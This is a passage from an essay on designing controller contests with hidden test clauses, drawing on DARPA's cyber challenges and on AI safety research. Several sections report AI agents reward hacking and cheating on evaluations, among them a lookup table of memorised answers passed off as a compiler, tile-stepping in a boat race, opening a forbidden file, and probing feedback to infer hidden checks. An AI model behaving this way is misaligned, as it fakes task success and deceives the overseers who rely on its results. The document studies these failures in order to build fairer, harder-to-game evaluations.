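Ammann plans to return to physical systems as the tools improve. In one design she describes, a certificate would cover the combined behaviour of the main controller, its monitor and its backup. ARIA has not yet decided whether to open another call for applications in 2027.

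## Withheld tests in practice: DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge and AI Cyber Challenge

ARIA's red team searches for whatever a specification has missed. DARPA has twice built a contest around a simpler check: running tests that the teams haven't seen. In the Cyber Grand Challenge (ended 2016) and the AI Cyber Challenge (ended 2025), fully automatic systems had to find and repair security flaws in software. "Fix the flaw" is a poor specification by itself, because a program that does nothing can't be exploited, so both contests also tested whether the repaired program still worked.

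### Scoring a repair in 2016

Seven systems reached the 2016 final, which lasted 96 rounds. Each system ran its own copies of the same small network programs, usually 15 at a time, and the organizers had planted flaws in all of them. A system could attack its rivals' copies and replace its own with patched versions. Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, explain how they and the other organizers designed the scoring. With the factor of 100 used in the official results, each program earned this much per round:

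score = 100 × availability × security × evaluation

The evaluation score was 1 plus the share of the six rivals that the system successfully attacked. The security score was 2 if no rival's attack on the program succeeded, and 1 otherwise. The availability score ranged from 0 to 1 and measured how well the program still worked.

To measure availability, the organizers had each program's author supply a generator that could produce thousands of test cases, along with the logic for judging the answers. The share of tests that a patched program passed determined its functionality score. A separate performance score depended on the largest of four overheads: extra memory, extra processor time, extra waiting time, and a quarter of the growth in file size. The first 5% of overhead carried no penalty. Availability was the lower of the two scores, so a patched program had to be both correct and efficient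 to score well.

The organizers ran the tests and sent each system its results. Systems could also analyze the network traffic to their programs, which probably included some of the test inputs, though not the logic for judging the answers.

Challenge authors also had to anticipate superficial defences. One kind of attack succeeded by extracting four bytes from a page of secret data. A patch could prevent this by corrupting the page. DARPA's *Submitting a Challenge Binary* therefore encourages authors to make the program depend on the secret, for example by using it as a list of passwords. A patch that corrupts the page then locks out legitimate users and fails the functionality tests.

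### A patch that stops the attack and loses points

Suppose rivals successfully attack a program in every round, and its owner has no working attack of its own. Without a patch, the program earns 100 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 100 points a round. The owner then installs a patch that stops the attack but slows the program, cutting its availability to 0.45. The organizers take the program offline for the round in which it is replaced, so it earns nothing that round, and they let rivals inspect the new version. It then earns 100 × 0.45 × 2 × 1 = 90 points a round. Over ten rounds, the program earns 810 points with the patch and 1,000 without it.

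| Points over ten rounds | Attacks succeed in every round | Attacks succeed in one round | No attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 1,000 | 1,900 | 2,000 |
| Flawless patch | 1,800 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Patch with availability 0.45 | 810 | 810 | 810 |

Even a flawless patch improved a team's own score overall only if it prevented successful attacks in more than two rounds. Patching also denied points to attackers, who could earn up to 33 points a round from each victim. A team competing closely with one rival might therefore have accepted the slow patch.

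### Decisions not to patch

The teams knew that replacing a program carried a penalty, and some put off patching because of it. One system generally patched a program only after a rival had broken into it. Another replaced all but three of its programs, whether or not anyone had attacked them, and went back to the flawed original if availability was poor. It sometimes withdrew patches that worked perfectly, because a different program on the same machine was using up the processor.

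Waiting to patch was the better strategy because rivals broke only 20 of the 82 programs in the final. A system that patched the other 62 in advance would have lost at least 12,400 points for no benefit, more than the roughly 8,000 points that separated the winner from the runner-up.

The blogger fuzyll (2016), in *the only winning move*, used the official data to calculate the score of an imaginary system that never patched or attacked anything. It would have earned 258,500 points and finished third, a place worth $750,000. The estimate may be somewhat high, because some attacks that failed against patched programs might have worked against the originals. The winner, Mayhem, did nothing for roughly the last 30 rounds because of a technical problem.

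Fuzyll contrasts the final with the qualifying event, where the organizers tested every patch against their own attacks and gave zero to any patch that stopped none of them. In the final, they left the attacking to the teams because they expected the programs to change so much that prepared attacks would soon stop working. Teams then lost no points for most of the planted flaws. Price and colleagues acknowledge that attacks by the organizers might have given teams more reason to patch.

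### How the performance test failed

The organizers wanted precise repairs, so they used the performance penalty to discourage general-purpose defences, which tend to make a program slower or larger. But the contest programs were so small that even one extra page of memory could ruin a score. To leave more room for repairs, the organizers added a PDF file to every program, along with a pointless calculation over its contents. Teams could discover this padding before the final. By deleting it, they saved enough memory and running time to add general-purpose defences with little or no penalty, and many patched programs used fewer resources than the originals.

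DARPA had also been vague about what it would measure, partly to make the score harder to game. Teams got an approximate scoring tool and could submit trial patches to see their scores, but some still misjudged the measure. Most teams avoided network filters, a defence the organizers had expected to be popular, and some said afterwards that they couldn't predict the penalty. Price and colleagues concluded that competitors need to understand exactly what the organizers measure. Organizers can explain the measure and still withhold the test cases.

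### The rules for a patch in 2025

The AI Cyber Challenge used real open-source projects, such as the curl download tool and the Wireshark network analyser, and the organizers planted flaws in their C or Java code. Seven finalists ran for about 143 hours without human help, and used large language models for much of the work. To prove a flaw, a system had to submit an input that crashed the program. Under DARPA's *AIxCC Procedures & Scoring Guide V2* (2025), a patch scored only if it met these conditions:

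- It applied to the source code, and the result compiled.
- The program passed all available functional tests.
- For at least one flaw, it stopped every crash that anyone had found, including the other teams and the organizers.
- It left the tests and the code that fed inputs to the program unchanged.

A patch was worth up to 6 points and a crashing input up to 2. Both lost value over time, falling to half at the deadline. Human reviewers could also check patches after the round. The guide prohibits "Superman defenses", meaning unrealistic patches that only hide a flaw. In its example, a program frees the same memory twice, and a team "repairs" it by deleting every instruction that frees memory.

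Teams knew these rules and the scoring formula in advance, but not which projects they would face. The functional tests could include the project's own public tests and others written by the organizers, and a system might not be able to run them. The organizers' and other teams' crashing inputs also stayed hidden. Trail of Bits, the security firm that later came second, wrote in *Kicking off AIxCC's Finals with Buttercup* (2025) that testing against everyone's inputs rewards patches that remove the cause of a flaw over ones that filter out a single input.

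Systems could learn about one kind of withheld test, the functional tests, by trial and error. A patch that failed them scored nothing but did not count against the team's accuracy, and the system could revise it and try again. The organizers applied the other kind, the pooled crashing inputs, only after the deadline, so nobody could tune a patch to them.

Inaccurate submissions reduced a team's score by a formula that tolerated occasional mistakes:

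multiplier = 1 − (1 − r)⁴

Here r is the share of accurate submissions. A team with half its submissions wrong lost about 6% of its points on that challenge. The company Theori lost 16.3 points to these penalties and finished third. Without them it would have finished second and won $1.5 million more.

As in 2016, some teams chose not to patch certain flaws. The winner, Team Atlanta, was one of three teams that submitted a patch only after finding a crashing input, according to Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025). Three others submitted patches without one, but waited for part of the time allowed before doing so. Theori waited at least 45 minutes.

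### Patches that passed and were wrong

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the finalists found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43. In the 2024 semifinal, the systems had found 22 planted flaws and patched 15. The finalists also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted and supplied 11 patches for them. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), which analysed the organizers' database, counts 25 real flaws found, 12 of which were patched.

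Those patches had passed the contest's tests, but that is weaker evidence than it sounds. Zhang and colleagues gave two simpler AI agents the 63 planted flaws, each with an input that crashed the program. They automatically checked whether each patched program compiled, no longer crashed on that input and passed the functional tests. Two reviewers then read the patches that passed all three checks.

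| Agent | Flaws with a patch that passed every automatic check | Correct after review | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 53 | 33 | 20 (38%) |
| MultiRetrieval | 57 | 31 | 26 (46%) |

Both agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and newer models would probably make fewer of these mistakes. The finalists also faced a harder test, because their patches had to withstand every team's inputs. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the finalists produced wrong patches too, though mostly at lower rates. The official accuracy figures, such as 84% for Team Atlanta's patches and 32% for Theori's, only roughly indicate the share of wrong patches, because they also count surplus patches as inaccurate.

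Some of the wrong patches treated only the symptom. When a program could get stuck in an endless loop, agents tended to add a fixed limit on the number of repetitions and leave the faulty loop in place. Other wrong patches changed what the program did. One patch to an image library stopped the crash but gave pixels at the edges the wrong colour, because the correct colour depends on neighbouring pixels. Another was supposed to stop malicious archives from writing outside their folder, but it also rewrote harmless links inside them. A third stopped a program from freeing memory twice by removing an instruction it still needed, which caused a memory leak.

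The functional tests missed these errors because nobody had written a test for edge colours or for that kind of link. Reviewing the patches took two person-weeks, whereas the AI models that wrote them cost about $340 to run. A contest with thousands of AI-written entries could not review them all this way, but it could review a random sample and publish the error rate next to the scores.

### From repaired programs to new controllers

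A controller contest also needs something like the availability score. The "super safe" car in the ABZ case study, which hardly moved, is the driving equivalent of a program that does nothing. The software contests had the advantage of an original program that already did its job apart from the flaw, so its behaviour showed what "still works" means. Under APR-Comp's *Evaluation*, the scoring rules of another program repair contest, the organizers apply this idea directly by generating private tests from a reference version that they consider correct.

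A new controller has no earlier version to match. If one car overtakes a lorry and another stays behind it, both may be driving well, so a test that compares their actions with a recorded drive would wrongly fail one of them. An existing controller could serve as the reference, but its faults would then become part of the test, as they could with the Lockheed Martin autopilot. Comparing outcomes, such as journey time or fuel use, is safer. Somebody still has to decide how much slower than the reference a safe car may be, and the specification should state that limit.

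Withheld test cases are also less useful for a controller that comes with a proof. In the software contests, a new input could always expose a bad patch, because the teams had proved nothing about the inputs they hadn't tried. A proof that a car never collides already covers every run the model allows. Extra runs can still reveal that the simulator differs from the model, but they can't make the proved clause more complete.

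Pooling the failures should work well for controllers. Organizers could save every situation in which any entry has an avoidable crash and test all the other entries in it. They should also add their own situations, since the 2016 teams left most of the planted flaws unexploited.

Both contests announced two aims, stopping the attack and keeping the program working, and withheld tests of those aims. The image patch with the wrong edge colours violated the second aim, even though no test caught it. If a driving contest announces "no collisions", a withheld run in which the front car brakes hard tests that aim. A withheld rule against braking for no reason, however, adds a new requirement, which a team can break even if it meets every announced requirement.

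## How hidden clauses could test safety beyond the written specification

Since at least 2017, AI safety researchers have graded agents on unannounced requirements. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a set of small grid worlds, each at most ten by ten cells. An agent moves around the grid and collects a visible reward. A second score, the performance function, is hidden from the agent and measures what the designers really wanted.

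In one world, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal, loses a point for every step, and finds a box in its way. The shortest route pushes the box permanently into a corner, and the hidden score deducts 10 points for this. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reports that the short route earns 45 visible points and 35 hidden ones, while a detour that pushes the box sideways earns 43 of each. Another world is a boat race that gives 3 points whenever the boat enters an arrow tile moving clockwise. The designers want laps, but stepping back and forth on one tile scores just as well. In a third, the agent should water tomatoes, but it can put a bucket over its head so that every plant looks watered.

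Leike and colleagues trained two learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps in each world. In four of the five worlds with a separate hidden score, both earned high rewards but did badly on the hidden score. They pushed the box into the corner, moved back and forth on the arrow tile, put on the bucket, and took a forbidden shortcut whenever the supervisor was away.

One objection to hidden clauses is that nobody can meet an aim they haven't been told. Leike and colleagues raise it when they ask how an agent should know that stepping back and forth is worse than sailing around the track. They reply that designers of real systems will also leave things out, so agents should follow the spirit of an objective, not the letter. They add that agents can learn the intention, for example by asking a human.

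This justifies the worlds as research problems, but a low score still isn't a fair judgment of A2C, which had no information about boats or tomatoes. Leike and colleagues write that they expected it to fail. A low score would be fairer to a contest team, whose members can read a description of the task and know what cars are for.

### Agents that know better

Language models can also explain what cars are for. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) put four models from 2025 into the same worlds without stating the aim. In the world with the absent supervisor, GPT-5-mini averaged 28 points on the visible score and 13 on the hidden one. In the boat race, it got stuck stepping on and off a single arrow tile.

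Another model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, sailed proper laps without being told to and got a hidden score of 48, about the maximum. Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored −9, which rose to 22 when the prompt told it to complete laps. Stating the aim helped a lot, but the more capable model did better without it. When Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models on the visible reward, the gap between the visible and hidden scores widened.

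One test world has an off switch and checks whether the agent lets itself be interrupted. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a very good hidden score in it because the model misidentified the interruption tile as something to collect and walked into it. A controller could pass a hidden clause for equally bad reasons, so a single pass is weak evidence.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that models that cheat on its tasks show they know users don't want this, and disavow cheating when asked. In *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein to show a manager its abilities. After seven rejected designs, it found a colleague's submission, wrote that it shouldn't look at the file, and opened it in its next action. An agent that shows it knows the aim can't be excused on the grounds that the aim was unstated.

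### Visible checks and hidden ones

The best data on what agents do when they can see some of the checks come from programming. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests of existing tasks so that they contradicted the written instructions. They told the models to follow the instructions, so any pass meant cheating. GPT-5 passed 76% of one set of tasks. Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero, but the models also did worse on the original tasks. A contest that hid its whole specification would hurt legitimate performance in the same way, so most clauses should stay public.

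*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) shows how to combine public and hidden checks. In each of its 30 tasks, an agent must build a complete program, such as a database, from a written description. The visible tests check one feature at a time. The hidden tests combine features that the description already requires to work together. A reference program passes both sets, so any program that follows the description should also pass.

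The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but often failed hidden ones. One agent, asked to write a C compiler, used an existing compiler to work out the right answers for the visible tests and stored them in a table of 2,900 lines. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search software discarded the real compiler because the table scored higher.

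Such exploits were rare. More often, an agent built features that worked separately but failed together. One database, for example, passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Publishing more demanding tests cut the gap between visible and hidden pass rates from 35 to 9 percentage points on the database task but widened it by 25 points on the compiler task. Organizers therefore can't count on a longer published specification to make hidden clauses unnecessary.

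A failed hidden test doesn't prove bad faith. In *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), some honest programs failed hidden tests because they were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three programs that relied on crude shortcuts passed all the hidden tests, which covered too little. OpenAI's Codex wrote the expected answers into its code on 0.7% of the sound problems, but on four of the nine problems whose published tests were faulty or rejected correct answers. Nine problems is a small sample, but it is plausible that organizers who publish an unreasonable clause give honest teams a reason to game it.

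The newest models differ widely in how often they cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the security startup Gray Swan, reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* lists 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. CheatBench, from September, plants opportunities to cheat in ten kinds of task and found rates from 11% for Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. The same model's cheating rate can thus be two or three times higher on a different set of tests.

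The trend is also unclear. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) found that cheating on five sets of agent tasks generally rose from release to release until GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Gray Swan's low figures for OpenAI and Anthropic suggest both companies have since made progress.

Even 0.8% would matter in a contest. Teams will probably have AI agents build their controllers over many attempts. If each attempt offers a chance to cheat and the agent takes 0.8% of them, 200 attempts include at least one cheat with a probability of

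1 − 0.992²⁰⁰ ≈ 80%

A team that submits whichever attempt scores best on the published clauses may well pick one that cheats, just as the search software picked the fake compiler. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's target of "very close to 0%".

### What organizers may fairly hide

A hidden clause can spell out something the published prose implies, extend a published clause to a longer time or a wider range of situations, or add a value the organizers never mentioned.

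The car that never brakes, which passed ARCH-COMP's 5-second gap rule and would later have hit the car ahead, shows the difference. Suppose the organizers publish that rule together with one sentence of prose: "The car follows other traffic safely for the whole trip and drives at about 30 metres per second when the road is clear." They might then hide these clauses:

| Hidden clause | Relation to the published text | The car that never brakes |
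|---|---|---|
| On a clear road, the speed stays between 28 and 32 m/s | implied by the prose | passes |
| The gap rule holds for 7 seconds | extends the time | fails after 6.6 seconds |
| The gap rule holds when the lead car starts at 25 m/s | extends the range | fails after about 3.4 seconds |
| The car never brakes harder than 1 m/s² | adds a value (comfort) | passes |

The two extensions test generalization in the ordinary sense by keeping the requirement and changing the situation. A controller that has learned to keep its distance passes, but one that has only learned to survive five seconds, like the never-braking car, fails. The speed clause instead tests whether the team designed for the prose or only for the formulas. A car that brakes to a standstill on an empty road fails this clause, though the never-braking car meets it by luck.

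The comfort clause mostly measures guessing. A team passes if it happened to care about comfort, and the most dangerous car in the contest gets full marks. A controller with a general preference for gentle, reversible actions would still satisfy more unannounced values than a reckless one, and Leike and colleagues would count that preference as a real solution. But ten clauses are too few to distinguish it from luck. Organizers could test new values and publish the results without scoring them.

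The prose description limits how far a hidden clause can fairly extend the written specification. "The whole trip" covers 7 minutes as well as 7 seconds. "Other traffic" covers a slower car ahead, but the sentence doesn't mention ice. In doubtful cases, the organizers could show a few drivers the prose and a run that violates the clause, then ask whether the car did what the prose described. If the drivers disagree, the clause adds a value that isn't in the prose.

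Phan and colleagues defend a similar standard for AI agents. They argue that an interviewer can expect independent work without listing every form of cheating. If a prohibition is spelled out, they add, the test becomes one of following instructions, and the agent can tell that someone is checking. But their own results depended heavily on wording. Their original chess prompt asked agents to beat the best chess algorithms, and cheating fell sharply when they instead asked agents to demonstrate their chess ability with other players. Many of the agents may simply have understood the first request differently.

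### How to prove a clause nobody has seen

A team in a verified contest submits proofs, but it can't prove that its controller satisfies a clause it doesn't know. Someone has to write the proofs for hidden clauses after the deadline, when the team can no longer change the controller.

The organizers could run a verifier themselves if they had every controller in a standard format and a tool that can handle the hidden clause. ARCH-COMP's tools had trouble with wide starting ranges, which a hidden extension adds. A proof for unlimited time usually relies on a set of states that the car never leaves, and teams can make the organizers' job easier by submitting that set. The organizers can then check whether every state in it satisfies the hidden clause, without analysing the network again. If every state does, the clause is proved. Otherwise the question stays open, because the car may never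 reach the states that fail. This check works only for clauses of the form "always (some condition on the current state)".

Organizers can search for violations in simulation with any controller, even one that no verifier can handle. Signal temporal logic can measure how close a run came to violating a clause. For the gap rule, this is the smallest difference between the actual gap and the required one. The search varies the starting state and the lead car's behaviour to try to bring that difference below zero. If it succeeds, the organizers can show the team the run that violated the rule.

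Failing to find a violation is much weaker evidence than finding one. After n random runs without a violation, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3/n of such runs violate the clause, or 0.3% for a thousand runs. But this bound applies only to runs drawn the same way as the tests. Prebet and colleagues' first network survived a thousand ordinary runs but crashed in almost every run with a braking front car and weaker brakes.

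The organizers could also reveal the clause and give the teams two weeks to prove it for the controllers they have already submitted. Each team knows its controller best, and AI systems have made proof search fast. But this favours teams with more computing power, and nobody can reuse the clause as a hidden test once it is public.

The best plan is to use all three methods, starting with the one that takes the least work. A search removes the controllers that plainly fail, the verifier settles what it can, and the teams get their two weeks for the rest. Each clause then ends up violated, proved or open. Counting "open" as a failure would penalize controllers that are safe but hard to analyse. That seems acceptable in a contest about verified controllers, as long as the teams know the rule in advance and the results list open clauses separately from violated ones.

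### How many clauses it takes

The simplest score is the one that Zhao and colleagues use:

gap = share of published clauses passed − share of hidden clauses passed

A controller that passes all the published clauses and seven of ten hidden ones has a gap of 30 percentage points. This number alone is ambiguous, because the hidden clauses may be harder. If a reference controller passes every clause, a gap of zero is at least possible.

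The organizers should also compare only controllers that pass the published clauses. *Countdown-Code* (2026) does the same for programs, because otherwise a model that fails every visible test would appear never to cheat.

Ten clauses give only a rough measurement. If a controller would pass 70% of all the clauses the organizers might have written, its result on ten of them has a standard error of about 14 percentage points. Ranking a controller that passes eight clauses above one that passes seven would therefore mostly reflect noise.

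Ten clauses are much better at exposing a bad controller. If it fails each one independently with probability 0.2, the chance that it fails at least one is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

Adding clauses raises this chance, but each one might also be wrong and reject a good controller. The last column assumes that this happens with a probability of 2% per clause:

| Hidden clauses | Exposes a controller that fails each with probability 0.2 | Exposes one that fails each with probability 0.05 | Wrongly rejects a good controller |
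|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 23% | 10% |
| 10 | 89% | 40% | 18% |
| 20 | 99% | 64% | 33% |
| 45 | nearly 100% | 90% | 60% |

A contest needs 45 hidden clauses to catch the better of the two bad controllers 90% of the time, but with that many, most good controllers also fail at least one. Organizers who want many hidden clauses therefore need either very accurate clauses or a person to review every failure.

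The 89% figure also depends on two generous assumptions: that the clauses are independent and that the search finds every violation. Ten clauses about braking distance may all test the same weakness. If they fall into two groups of five, and a controller always passes or fails all five clauses in a group together, the chance of exposing it drops to 36%. If the ten clauses are independent but the search finds only 70% of violations, the chance is 78%.

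A clean record covers only the clauses the organizers thought of. Leike and colleagues write that a test suite can show a problem but can't prove its absence. Phan and colleagues warn that a low score means only that an agent ignored the opportunities they planted.

### How feedback gives the clauses away

Every hidden score shown during the contest reveals something about the hidden clauses, though teams would like to see their scores and a public ranking would make the contest more exciting. Suppose the gap rule applies over a window whose hidden length is between 5 and 60 seconds. A team submits a controller that follows the car ahead properly for 32 seconds and then ignores it. If the controller passes, the window is 32 seconds or shorter. By halving the remaining range each time, the team finds the length to the nearest second in six submissions.

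AI agents can exploit such signals too. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* uses them deliberately, requiring agents in five gridworlds to work out the unstated safety aim from experience. That is useful for training a safe agent, but it would defeat the purpose of a hidden clause. Feedback can also increase cheating. When Zhong and colleagues let models resubmit after failed tests, success on solvable tasks rose from 80% to 83%, but cheating on one set of impossible tasks rose from 33% to 38%.

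Statisticians have developed ways to answer repeated questions about hidden data without revealing much about it. In *The Reusable Holdout* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues compare each result on the public data with the result on the hidden data. If the two nearly agree, the team sees only the public result and learns almost nothing new. If they differ, the team sees the hidden result with random noise added, and this counts against a fixed limit. *The Ladder*, by Blum and Hardt (2015), is a simpler method that announces a new score only when a submission beats the team's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score, so a team that makes many tiny changes can't see which ones help.

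Both methods need a lot of hidden data. With ten clauses, each is worth ten points, so noise large enough to hide a single clause would make the score useless. The methods work better on hidden starting states. If a public clause covers thousands of these, the organizers can run a Ladder on them during the contest and save the hidden clauses for a single evaluation at the end. The AI Cyber Challenge similarly waited until after the deadline to apply its pooled crashing inputs.

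There is some evidence that leakage does less damage in practice than in theory. Kaggle, a website for machine learning contests, ranks entries on one hidden data set during a contest and on another at the end. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues compared the two rankings in more than a hundred contests and found little sign that participants had substantially adapted to the first data set. But most such contests draw both data sets from the same source and use many examples, whereas hidden clauses are few and each is different. The participants were also people working before AI agents were available, and an agent can run the six-step search above for every clause.

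### A protocol

A cryptographic commitment assures the teams that nobody changed the hidden clauses after seeing the entries. The organizers run the text of a clause and a long random number through a hash function and publish the result, a short string of characters. Changing a single letter of the clause would produce a different string, and nobody can compute the clause from the string. The random number is necessary because hidden clauses are easy to guess. Without it, a team could hash the gap rule with every window from 5 to 60 seconds and see which result matches the published string.

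A contest could then proceed like this:

1. Before the teams start, the organizers publish the prose, the public clauses and the number of hidden clauses. They have already written the hidden ones, each with a note of the sentence in the prose that justifies it.
2. Outsiders who have no entry in the contest read the hidden clauses in confidence. They reject any that add a value, and check that one controller can satisfy all the rest together with the public ones.
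3. The organizers publish a separate commitment for each clause that remains, along with the verifier, the search program and the time each may use.
4. The teams submit their controllers, and the organizers archive them.
5. A public lottery picks ten of, say, thirty clauses. The organizers reveal these with their random numbers, and anyone can recompute the strings.
6. The organizers test every controller and publish the violating run for each failure. Teams have two weeks to prove open clauses and to appeal.
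7. The revealed clauses join the public specification for the next contest. The other twenty stay hidden.

The second step has to consider the clauses together, because clauses that are easy to meet separately may be impossible to meet together. A car that never brakes meets the comfort limit of 1 metre per second squared, and a car that brakes hard can easily meet "no collision for the whole trip". But if the lead car brakes to a standstill from the benchmark's worst starting position, no controller can satisfy both clauses. The following car needs about 456 metres to stop at 1 metre per second squared, and it has only about 351 (the 79 metres between the cars plus the 272 that the lead car covers while stopping).

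Hashing proves that the organizers didn't change the text, but not that they kept it secret. The lottery limits the damage from a leak, because a team that has learned five of the thirty clauses will know, on average, fewer than two of the ten that count.

The organizers have to retire the revealed clauses because the next generation of agents will have read them. NIST, the US standards agency, describes this problem in agent evaluations, where an agent with internet access may find the solutions to a public benchmark online. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. Organizers who reveal their clauses can't do this, so they have to write about ten new ones each time.

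### Hidden clauses under the three designs

If the organizers write the specification, someone else should write the hidden clauses. An organizer who chose a 5-second window because it seemed long enough won't think to test a 7-second one in a hidden clause, but a separate author would. Having a separate author would also make the organizers less tempted to leave gaps in the public text for the hidden clauses to cover.

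If the teams write their own specifications, a hidden clause tests both the controller and the specification. Software can check whether the team's guarantees imply the clause. If they don't and the controller violates the clause, the team overlooked a requirement. If the controller satisfies it anyway, the team either built something better than it could specify or was lucky. The clauses have to use the plant's quantities, such as gap and speed, because each team may define terms like "free lane" differently. The contest also needs a rule that if the organizers' prose allows the front car to make an emergency stop, a team can't escape a hidden clause about emergency stops by assuming they never happen.

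Hidden clauses are easiest to produce when the organizers collect requirements from experts. If the experts supply forty requirements, the organizers can publish the most critical ones and draw the hidden clauses at random from the rest. The hidden and public clauses then come from the same people, so a gap between a controller's results on the two sets is easier to interpret. But a random draw will also pick requirements that nobody could infer from the prose, such as a hospital's rule about which ward gets a scarce drug first. The outside reviewers have to move those to the public list. The experts also have to keep the hidden clauses secret until the deadline, which is difficult if they work for a company that has entered the contest.

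### Objections

People who have to obey a rule normally have a right to know it. Under the protocol, teams know the intent, how many clauses are hidden, and that every scored clause must follow from the prose. Drivers accept something similar when a law requires them to drive with due care. But a team that knows the intent but not the formula only partly understands what the organizers measure, which already caused trouble in the Cyber Grand Challenge. Hidden clauses are therefore better suited to ranking controllers or warning about them than to deciding whether a company may sell one.

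Secrecy also reduces scrutiny. Errors survived for years even in ARCH-COMP's public text, and only a handful of people can read a hidden clause before the deadline. Because the wider public can check it only afterwards, the results should remain provisional until the appeals are over. A requirement important enough to test should not be hidden when the controller is already on the road, but in a simulated contest, publishing it a few months late harms nobody.

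Some hidden clauses will be wrong even after review. Zhong and colleagues had a language model write their contradictory software tests, then ran each test against the original repair and an empty one, both of which should fail. This check removed 8.8% of one set and 3.4% of the other. Organizers could similarly check clauses against a few known controllers, such as one that never brakes, one that hardly moves, and one that drives carefully. A clause that the careful controller fails is probably too strict, and one that all the bad controllers always pass may be vacuous.

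If someone finds an error in a hidden clause after the reveal, the organizers should drop that clause for every team. If they repaired it, they would be choosing the new wording when they already knew who would win under it.
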